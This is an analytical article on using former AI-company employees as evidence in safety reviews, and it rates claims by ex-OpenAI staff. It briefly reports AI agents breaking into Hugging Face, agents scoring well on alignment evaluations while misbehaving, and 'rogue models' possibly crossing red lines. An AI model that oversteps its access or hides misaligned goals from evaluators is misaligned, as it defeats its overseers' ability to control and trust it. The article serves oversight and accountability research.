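# Former AI company employees as sources on safety practice

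## Why safety reviewers turn to people who have left

Former employees of artificial intelligence companies have become a regular source of evidence about how those companies handle safety. Since 2024, researchers and safety staff have left OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers and then described the safety work they saw there, mostly to criticise it and sometimes to defend it. Some gave interviews or published essays, and others testified. Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that the New York City Council heard three former employees on 5 October 2026, two of them under subpoena, while it considered a package of AI bills.

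The former employees worked for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its scores across a wide range of capability tests trail those of the best models by a year at most. Many frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous, such as help with building a biological weapon or with a large cyberattack, and what the company will do when a model reaches them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one by May 2025, a figure cited in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

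In a safety review, people outside the responsible team or company assess whether a developer's safety claims are true or whether it follows its framework. The reviewer may be an auditor, an evaluation organisation such as METR, a regulator, or a legislative inquiry like the one in New York. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews, which check whether the company does what it promised in its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and its implementation would contain the risk. A company with a weak framework could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

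An account is what a former employee says, in public or to a reviewer, about practice at the developer. Some accounts amount to whistleblowing, in which a current or former insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. Many are milder and describe how a decision was made.

Reviewers need former employees because the developer holds almost all the evidence. If a framework requires certain tests before a model's release, a reviewer checking that the company ran them properly wants the test logs, the name of whoever approved the release, and any objections colleagues raised, all of which are on the company's systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed safety practices and pre-deployment testing among the areas where outsiders know too little. Brundage and colleagues point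 out that what companies do publish rarely shows the conditions under which they ran an evaluation, or whether they softened or withheld a bad result. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since details of a safeguard can help an attacker defeat it.

Information is also scarce inside the company. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who implement a safety framework and nearly everyone else, including senior management and the board. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that managers at each level have an incentive to pass good news upward, so those at the top may receive only a small fraction of the information they need to judge a risk. An executive can therefore sign an inaccurate statement about safety practice while believing it is true.

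### What a developer can show a reviewer

Homewood and colleagues list 24 sources a compliance review could use and sort them into four tiers, roughly from stated intentions down to running systems.

| Tier | What it covers | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the company intends to govern safety | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed management statements, public documents | Too general to reveal gaps between policy and practice |
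| Procedural | How the company turns policy into procedure | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails, interviews with process owners | Omits culture, tacit knowledge and unwritten norms |
| Operational | What staff do day to day | Staff interviews, casual conversations, meetings, walkthroughs of a workflow | Takes up staff time and can expose sensitive security knowledge |
| Technical | The models and their infrastructure | Model access, evaluation results, system logs, the reviewer's own tests | Needs specialist skill and computing power, and risks theft of intellectual property |

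Including more tiers of sources makes a review's findings firmer but raises its cost and the risk of leaks. The paper concerns voluntary reviews, so the company decides which tiers to include. A "minimalist" review uses only structural sources. A "more ambitious" one adds procedural sources and staff interviews. A "comprehensive" one uses all four tiers, though the company may still exempt sources it considers particularly sensitive or costly.

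The operational tier has a row for staff interviews, which are meant to uncover how processes and controls work in daily practice. A former employee might describe exactly that, but former employees have no row. The nearest entry is "external inquiries", in which the reviewer asks an outside party to confirm the existence and extent of its dealings with the company. That would suit a consultant whom the developer claims to have hired, but it is a poor fit for someone who spent three years on the safety team. Brundage and colleagues adapted a similar list for their auditing proposal, and it also includes staff interviews and casual conversations with employees but not former staff.

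This is probably because both lists mostly describe access that a company can grant. A developer can open its logs or make an engineer available, but it has much less control over whether a former engineer talks to a reviewer. That makes former staff awkward to include in an agreed procedure, but also useful, because they are among the few sources with inside knowledge that a reviewer can approach without the developer's permission.

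The omission matters most at the level of scrutiny that was usual when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They grade audits into four assurance levels and place the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest, where auditors spend a few weeks on a particular system and take company statements "largely at face value". They say such an audit cannot detect gaps between documentation and actual practice. They include protected whistleblowing channels and bounties for insiders as a check on concealment, but only at the highest levels, which they judged not yet feasible.

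### Why current staff hold back

Homewood and colleagues cite research in which current employees told reviewers in interviews about compliance problems they had kept from upper management. But their paper also describes self-censorship as a significant limitation of any review, and attributes it to psychological, organisational and legal causes. Resigning changes each of these causes to a different degree.

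The main psychological reason current employees hold back is fear of retaliation by managers or peers. A current example is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR while METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In a post included in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. OpenAI replied, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

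Neither side has published enough for an outsider to tell whose version is true. OpenAI alleges a breach beyond what the researchers describe in their letter, but does not say what it was. Either way, an employee will probably consider the dismissals when deciding how frankly to answer METR's next question.

Developers do promise protection. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, told the New York hearing that the company has strong internal policies against retaliation. She added that she took no part in the decision to dismiss the three. Under xAI's safety framework, employees may report non-compliance anonymously. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates this commitment fairly well for speak-up culture but finds it light on detail.

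Leaving removes the most direct form of retaliation, since a company cannot dismiss someone who has gone. It protects less against other forms, because frontier AI is a small industry and a critic may need a reference or a job from a former colleague. Homewood and colleagues also mention a psychological cause of silence, the belief that speaking up will change nothing. Leaving weakens that belief too, if only because the person can now choose a different audience.

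The organisational causes are money and group loyalty. Employees want to keep high pay, and a team may develop a "code of silence" about its failures. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could act as such a reward. Resigning weakens these pressures by ending the salary and loosening the loyalty, but many leavers keep vested equity, which is shares or share-like units they have already earned. Someone whose savings are largely in a developer's shares still has a reason to avoid harming its valuation.

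Leaving a company reduces legal worries less than it reduces other reasons for holding back. Employees may fear that a frank answer will later be used as evidence of negligence because it shows that the company knew of a danger and did nothing. They may also fear breaching a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to disclose non-public information. The first fear probably fades for most people who leave, since they no longer have to protect the employer, though perhaps not for someone who took part in the decision under review. The confidentiality agreement still binds them after they leave, usually with no time limit for trade secrets, and some have signed further agreements on leaving.

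A former employee can be less free to talk to a reviewer than a current one. When a company commissions a review, its managers can tell staff what they may discuss, as Homewood and colleagues recommend. A former employee doesn't have that clearance unless someone obtains it.

The case for former staff is that they have seen practice from the inside, no longer depend on the developer for a salary, and can speak without its invitation. Experience elsewhere also supports using insiders. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers 30 known cases across 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, in which over 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were insiders. That figure does not measure how often insiders' allegations are right.

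The most familiar doubt about former employees is that those who resigned in anger or were dismissed may remember selectively or want to do damage. Their knowledge also starts to go out of date once they lose access to the developer's internal systems, documents and meetings. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a formal audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as models and settings change, although they expect governance and safety culture to change more slowly. Former employees may also have remaining confidentiality duties that force them to withhold the document that would prove their point, and a listener cannot easily tell whether that document exists.

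### What an account is good for

How much these doubts matter depends on whether the reviewer uses the account as a lead, as evidence for a specific fact, or as expert opinion. The New York hearing produced an example of each, and Gioino's report includes enough of the testimony to tell them apart.

Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September, told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies. "And people do not check it that carefully anymore," he said. This is thin evidence, because it does not identify a team, a codebase or a period, and "carefully" has no agreed measure, but it is a good lead. A reviewer with access to internal records could draw a random sample of recent code changes and check who approved each one, how long the approval took and how many faults turned up later. If the records show thorough checking,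 the review will have taken a little extra time and produced a finding in the developer's favour. Even a resentful or out-of-date source can supply a useful lead, since the finding will rest on the records.

Evidence for a specific fact has to meet a higher standard. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June after the company signed a Pentagon contract he opposed. He told the council he had sent Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. He said Hassabis passed the material to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, "who never finished evaluating it", and Google signed in the meantime.

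Turner knows first-hand that he sent the pages, and the claim is easy to check because they had a sender, a recipient and presumably a date. Unless he also watched Dafoe and Larter work, his account of what they did with the pages must rely on what they told him or on the lack of an answer. A reviewer would want to hear from them before recording that part as fact. The two claims therefore deserve different weight, even though they came in the same passage of testimony.

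Turner also put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", while Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of advanced AI. These are opinions, and a developer's internal logs and emails could not confirm them. A reviewer can assess them as a court assesses expert testimony, by asking what the person's expertise covers, how they reached their estimate and whether equally informed people disagree. In this case they do. Dugan reports that when the council's speaker asked company executives to quantify the worst-case risk, Dwyer answered "I don't know".

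Fact and opinion can be hard to separate when a witness uses facts to support an opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, testified that developers are poor at noticing when a model's goals have gone wrong and will soon be worse at it. He cited the Hugging Face break-in, saying that the agents involved had reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and that OpenAI took days to find out. He had been gone for about two years by then and was relying on OpenAI's disclosure. A reviewer should take the facts from that disclosure and METR's investigation, and go to Kokotajlo for his judgement of what they imply.

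## What former OpenAI staff said in 2024 and 2025, and how it held up

By the time of the New York hearing, Kokotajlo had been criticising OpenAI in public for more than two years. He was part of an early wave of departures, mostly by people who worked on the long-term risks of AI. Enough time has passed to compare what they said with what came out later. Six former employees gave prominent accounts between May 2024 and July 2025, of which five were critical to some degree and one was largely favourable.

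This section gives each of the former employees' main claims one of four ratings. A claim is confirmed if OpenAI has acknowledged it or a public record establishes it. It is partly supported if other evidence supports it but does not fully establish it, and disputed if another insider contradicts it. It is not testable if it has no agreed measure, if it is a prediction whose date has not arrived, or if the evidence is in records that only OpenAI can access.

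### Jan Leike and the promised compute

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. The team's task was to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Leike had come from DeepMind and worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to OODA Loop. His last day was 16 May 2024, and the next day he explained his resignation in a series of posts on X.

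He complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his own team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months, which made its research harder and harder to do. Compute is processing time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and a team cannot run large experiments without it.

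Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The company confirmed that it had disbanded Superalignment and was moving its members into other research groups. In a longer post, Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, said safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. As the press reported them, neither reply addressed the complaint about compute.

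Leike's general complaint can't be tested as he worded it. A reviewer would have to restate it as something measurable, such as the share of staff assigned to safety or the number of launches that went ahead over a safety team's objection. The complaint about compute is already measurable, and OpenAI had published a figure to compare against.

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got anything close to that. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than the promised share. Between budget rounds, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects, but senior managers routinely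 rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, were involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

The claim that managers refused the requests is easier to accept than the claim that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had no schedule. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. When OpenAI closed the team about ten months later, the team should have received roughly 4 per cent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 if the rate was 5 per cent a year, or between 1 and 2 per cent if most of it was due in the fourth year. The team might therefore have received far less than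 20 per cent and still been on course under either of those schedules.

The better argument against OpenAI is that it closed the team with more than three years left, so any compute it was holding back for the fourth year could no longer go to that team. OpenAI could answer that it made the promise to a research effort, and that the reassigned staff continued the work in other groups. To judge that defence, a reviewer would need to know how much compute those staff received after May 2024.

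All six of Kahn's sources were anonymous and told him they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. OODA Loop relays a separate report in which a member of the team said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, but that person may be one of Kahn's six. William Saunders's later testimony is more useful because he gave it under his own name. He told the Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get resources. The claim of a shortage is therefore partly supported, but confirming it would require usage figures.

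Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with the standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning. Both accounts support the claim of a shortage, but a shortage that began in the summer of 2023 cannot be entirely a result of the boardroom fight.

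Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, left in the same week and seemed to give the opposite verdict. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had had no access to the team's work since November, so Leike was a much better witness to how it fared in its last six months.

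In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Salib (2024) concluded from the departures that the company had given up on AI safety. He argued that OpenAI was probably the best place in the world to do safety research, so people who sincerely feared AI would not otherwise have left. He rejected the possibility that the team had become obsolete and its two leaders were trying to stay relevant, because both could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. That is a fair answer to the charge of self-interest. His main inference is weaker, because it depends on OpenAI having had no serious rival as an employer, and Leike soon moved to Anthropic. Leike's departure shows that he expected to get more done elsewhere, which could be true even if OpenAI still did a good deal of safety work.

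### Daniel Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and quit in April 2024, refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. That August, he said in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left, a drop of about 47 per cent.

Public sources name twelve people who may be among the 14. Goldman lists eight who left after the May resignations, including the co-founder John Schulman. Leike, Sutskever and Kokotajlo himself bring the total to eleven, and Salib mentions a twelfth, Cullen O'Keefe of the governance team. It is unclear from the article whether Kokotajlo included all of them in his group.

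The figure of 30 is less reliable because it depends on who counts as an AGI safety researcher, which Kokotajlo decided himself. He had also left before most of the people on Goldman's list, so he knew of their exits from outside the company, though he still had friends there. His count follows one group over time and seems to leave out anyone OpenAI later hired or transferred into similar work. He acknowledged that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. The original group's fall from 30 to 16 therefore does not necessarily mean that AGI safety research shrank by half.

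An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. The spokesperson did not dispute the count in that statement. The count is partly supported, and a reviewer with staff lists for January and August 2024 could check it quickly.

Kokotajlo thought people left because they were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. He suspected that many shared his belief that the company was close to AGI and unready for it, but admitted that he could not speak for all of them. Exit interviews might help establish why people left, although someone leaving on good terms has little reason to be frank in one.

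People also disagree about whether the loss mattered. Goldman notes that prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought fears that AI threatens humanity were overblown. Someone who agreed with them could accept Kokotajlo's figures and see little harm, since OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its existing models. But Goldman points out that some of the best methods for controlling existing models came from people working on AGI safety, so the two groups' work was not entirely separate.

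### William Saunders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony from AI company insiders. They included William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and had signed the right-to-warn open letter that June. In *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) said that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is probably the most serious checkable claim in this group of accounts.

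Saunders did not say that anyone had stolen anything. He also didn't describe or date the vulnerabilities, or say which three years he had worked at OpenAI. Leaving out the technical details was sensible in a public hearing, but it prevents anyone outside OpenAI from checking his claim. A reviewer could ask him in private which systems he meant and when, and then ask OpenAI for the access lists, security tickets and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) from then. His claim would be true as worded if the records showed that hundreds of people could reach the model, even if OpenAI had since fixed the problem, but false if only a few dozen could.

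Saunders expected OpenAI to reply that it was improving, but he told the senators that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. Evidence of later improvement would help show whether that doubt was justified, but not whether his claim about the past was true. The security claim can't be tested with public evidence.

His second claim was about tests for dangerous capabilities. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of this testing but said the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". The written testimony contains no example of this.

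Some relevant evidence emerged in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes a video deposition in which Murati said that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. The board reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no.

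Murati was a senior executive testifying about a conversation she took part in, so her testimony is strong evidence of what she heard. It is weaker support for Saunders, because it concerns one model and an attempt to skip a review does not show how good the testing was. Murati also now runs a rival AI company. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued after the legal deadline. A verdict on that ground would not settle any question about the company's safety practice. Saunders's claim about deployment is partly supported.

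He also told the senators it was plausible that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years", or by September 2027. His main example was an international computer science competition that he had spent years training for at school. He said OpenAI's new o1 system had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. He conceded that significant gaps remained between such a system and AGI.

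Saunders's forecast can't be tested yet, and it may be hard to judge even after the deadline, because something plausible may still not happen. The forecast is mainly useful to a reviewer for explaining his other claims. A weakness in access controls matters more to someone who thinks the systems they protect could do most human jobs within three years.

### Miles Brundage on readiness

Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had been head of policy research and then senior advisor for AGI readiness. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he described his last role as advising the company's executives and board on how prepared they were, and called it essentially his dream job.

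The most widely repeated line from Brundage's post was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* repeated it in 2025 while recounting the departures of safety staff. Brundage had added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial, and that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question, though he thought the remaining gaps were substantial. With those qualifications, the line is a much weaker criticism of OpenAI, since a company can be unready for a technology that doesn't exist yet and still be preparing well.

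His position gave the judgement weight, as few people can have had a better view of the question. But he defined readiness broadly, as the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially. Two informed people could disagree about whether the same company met that standard, so the claim can't be tested as it stands.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a more usable standard. Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that some AI safety experts thought the company's rogue models might mean it had already passed its own red lines. The level at issue was Critical, which a model reaches by finding and exploiting unknown security flaws across many well-defended systems without help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI undertakes to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate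 safeguards. A reviewer can ask whether a particular model met that definition and whether development stopped. The answers would be strong evidence about readiness in 2026 but weak evidence about readiness in October 2024.

Brundage also complained that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). He accepted that a company may reasonably set some limits, and noted that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish about AGI risk, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish.

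The two accounts agree, which makes it more likely that OpenAI tightened its limits on publishing, but both men worked on policy and governance and may have been describing the same few disputes. Neither listed papers that OpenAI had blocked or cut. The company's publication review records should show how many papers staff submitted each year, how long approval took and what changes reviewers demanded. Without those records, the claim is partly supported.

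Brundage's statement that OpenAI was breaking up his AGI Readiness team and distributing its members among other groups has been confirmed. His former colleague Rosie Campbell testified in 2026 that she too had learned of plans to dissolve the team (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The breakup alone is little evidence of the quality of safety work, because distributing specialists can either spread or weaken their influence. Brundage was not hostile to the company. He said OpenAI had offered to support his independent work, and that he was excited to see it invest more in safety culture.

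### Steven Adler, in general and in particular

Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years and led safety research and programmes for product launches and longer-term AI systems. He left late in 2024 and announced it on X on 27 January 2025. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him calling the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". Adler also wrote that no lab had a solution for aligning AI with human goals, and that racing faster made anyone less likely to find one in time.

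Adler criticized the whole industry and did not accuse OpenAI of any particular failure. He argued that even a company that wanted to be careful would be pressured by rivals who cut corners, so all of them would speed up. Nolan's article includes no response from OpenAI, but the company had already conceded Adler's main factual point. When it launched Superalignment in 2023, it said it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. That admission was eighteen months old when Adler wrote and covered only OpenAI, so it only partly supports him.

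Three months later Adler made a much narrower claim, that the Preparedness Framework OpenAI had revised in April 2025 no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower set of examples. It can bring out abilities that the original model does not show, so a developer that tests only the original may underestimate what someone could do with it. Adler said OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". According to Fortune (2025), he also said that he was happy overall to see the framework updated and that OpenAI had not strictly had to do the work.

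Unlike the other claims, this one doesn't take inside knowledge to check, because readers can compare the old and new frameworks themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section headed "Testing scope", and Fortune reported the missing requirement as a fact. Whether OpenAI made the change "quietly" depends on whether its own summary of the changes included it. Adler's time at the company was still useful, since someone who had run safety programmes there would know which sentence to look for.

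The framework's text shows only what OpenAI has committed to do. The company might have kept testing fine-tuned models without promising to, or neglected the tests while the promise was in force. Only test records could show whether either happened, so the claim is partly supported at best if it is taken as evidence that actual safety work declined. Losing one requirement also doesn't make the whole framework worse. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better", mostly for its structure and its attention to misaligned models in use inside the company, but still "totally inadequate".

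The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came into public dispute in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that the company had broken California's AI safety law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was in compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used the model's safety report to clarify language in the framework that it considered ambiguous. When a company and its critics read a commitment differently, someone who helped run the process can tell a reviewer how staff understood it at the time. Adler has also proposed a minimum testing period for frontier models, in a post recommended in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with him. Such a rule would leave less room for interpretation because a reviewer could check compliance by comparing two dates.

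### A favourable account from the product side

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding tool Codex, published his reflections on the company in July 2025, shortly after leaving. He wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the blogs and forums that criticise AI companies. He said that many people were developing safety systems and that everyone he had met was trying to do the right thing. He saw more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as an AI that seeks power. He said some people did work on the theoretical risks, but those risks weren't the focus.

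French-Owen's account needs the same scrutiny as the critics' accounts. He built products, so he knew the safety teams mainly as a colleague from another part of the company. His phrase "a large number" is no more precise than the critics' "a backseat". His remark about good intentions covers only the people he met, and well-meaning staff can still run a poor test.

On the direction of the work, though, French-Owen agrees with Leike, Altman and Brockman, who disagreed about almost everything else. Leike had wanted more preparation for the next generation of models, and Altman and Brockman had answered that they would emphasize testing existing models. A year later French-Owen, who was friendly to OpenAI, reported that practical risks were getting most of the attention. They differ over whether OpenAI made the right choice, but there is little sign that they dispute what it chose. This partly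 supports French-Owen's account, though checking his "large number" would require a headcount.

His account also allows a rough comparison with Kokotajlo's figures. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, notes that OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people during French-Owen's time of just over a year, which left him in "the top 30% by tenure". If so, around 900 people had been there at least as long as he had, and most of the original 1,000 must have stayed. Kokotajlo's group lost nearly half its members within months. The periods differ and the numbers are round, so this is only weak evidence that the AGI safety staff left at an unusually high rate.

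### Claims and outcomes

| Source of the claim | Claim | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Safety took second place to products | Not testable | No agreed measure |
| Leike, May 2024 | His team was short of compute | Partly supported | Anonymous sources and Saunders agree, but without usage figures |
| Kahn's sources, May 2024 | OpenAI never delivered the promised 20 per cent | Partly supported | OpenAI closed the team early, but the promise had no schedule |
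| Kahn's sources, May 2024 | The shortage got worse after November 2023 | Disputed | One source said it was there from the start |
| Kokotajlo, August 2024 | About 14 of 30 AGI safety staff had left | Partly supported | Names account for most leavers, but the 30 is his own count |
| Saunders, September 2024 | Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Not testable | The records are inside OpenAI |
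| Saunders, September 2024 | OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigour | Partly supported | Murati's testimony concerns a single model |
| Saunders, September 2024 | AGI is plausible within three years | Not testable | The period runs to September 2027 |
| Brundage, October 2024 | No frontier lab is ready for AGI | Not testable | No agreed standard of readiness |
| Brundage, October 2024 | OpenAI was tightening limits on publishing | Partly supported | Kokotajlo agrees, but neither lists affected papers |
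| Brundage, October 2024 | OpenAI was breaking up his team | Confirmed | Campbell's testimony |
| Adler, January 2025 | No lab has a solution to alignment | Partly supported | OpenAI said the same of itself in 2023 |
| Adler, April 2025 | The new framework dropped tests of fine-tuned models | Partly supported | Fortune reported it as fact, but test records would have to show the effect |
| French-Owen, July 2025 | Many staff work on safety, mostly on practical risks | Partly supported | Fits the approach Altman and Brockman described, but without a headcount |

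The claims that could be checked were mostly about teams, staff numbers, resources and written rules, and they have held up fairly well. One is confirmed, most have some support, and the only dispute is over when a shortage began. None has proved plainly false. But this record is weaker than it looks, because the vaguest claims were almost impossible to disprove and much of the support comes from other former employees. The judgments about culture and readiness and the forecast of AGI are about as unsettled now as when the former staff made them.

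The sample is small and not random. These six people drew attention because they held senior posts, spoke to reporters or Congress, or wrote something that many people read. Critics also collect such accounts. Two watchdog groups used insider accounts, among other material, to compile "The OpenAI Files", which questions the company's commitment to safety (Fortune, 2025). People who leave without strong views are less likely to publish their views. All six also worked at one company, so their record doesn't show how reliable former employees of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would be.

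## The right-to-warn letter of June 2024

Before Kokotajlo gave his count and Saunders testified, both men signed an open letter about what people in their position were free to say. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 4 June 2024 with 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI staff and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. The only other current employee was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

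Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did. One would expect roughly this pattern if current staff feared retaliation, as some signatories said they did. But 13 people who chose to sign a letter about retaliation are too small and self-selected a group to show how common that fear was at either company. Readers also can't confirm where the six anonymous signatories worked.

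### The argument and its premises

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues from five premises that staff need protection when they speak about the risks of AI. The signatories did not try to prove that AI is dangerous. In the references, they quoted nine statements by developers, governments and groups of experts, including OpenAI's warning of "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". A developer could hardly reject a premise it had published itself, though outsiders learned nothing new from the quotations.

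The signatories began by claiming that developers hold a good deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. Few people dispute this. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy found the same lack of transparency a year later, and any company that defends its confidentiality rules assumes that it has information to keep private.

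The signatories added that companies have only weak duties to share this information with governments, none to share it with civil society, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The claim about duties is now dated, since California enacted transparency requirements for frontier developers in September 2025, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts. The claim about financial motives is harder to test, but OpenAI's boardroom fight of November 2023 supports it. The signatories doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could replace outside oversight, and OpenAI had such a structure, a non-profit board that could dismiss the chief executive. When the board dismissed Altman, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published on the day of the letter, points out that their equity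 stood to be worth millions if OpenAI operated like a conventional start-up. Altman returned and most of the old board left.

Voluntary disclosure has been patchy since then. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, compiles its *AI Safety Index* (2026) from public material and a company survey. The index covers nine developers, five of which returned the survey. Some of the other four may not have wanted to help an advocacy group. Still, the response rate is consistent with the signatories' claim, which was only that the public could not rely on "all" of the companies to share information voluntarily.

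Their next premise was that current and former employees are "among the few people" who can hold developers to account. Outside organisations that test models before release are the obvious alternative. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gives several of them early access, but that their pre-release results are covered by a non-disclosure agreement or need its approval to be published. It also said that outside tests of its most capable public model finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Until those tests finished, staff were almost the only people who could notice a problem during that internal use.

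The signatories then wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" except to the companies themselves. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the letter itself voiced concerns, and Kokotajlo told the New York Times the same day that OpenAI was "recklessly racing". The agreements restrict the details that would support such concerns. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's survey *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but exempted reports made internally or to regulators. In June 2024 staff had reason to doubt any such assurance, because OpenAI had only just retreated from exit terms that put departing critics' vested equity at risk.

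The last premise matters most for a reviewer. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, a developer might promise in its safety framework to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and a manager might skip the test to meet a launch date. An American employee who reported this in June 2024 might have had no illegal act to point to, even if the decision was dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues described the same gap in 2025, noting that conduct can create a clear risk and break a company's own policy without breaking any law.

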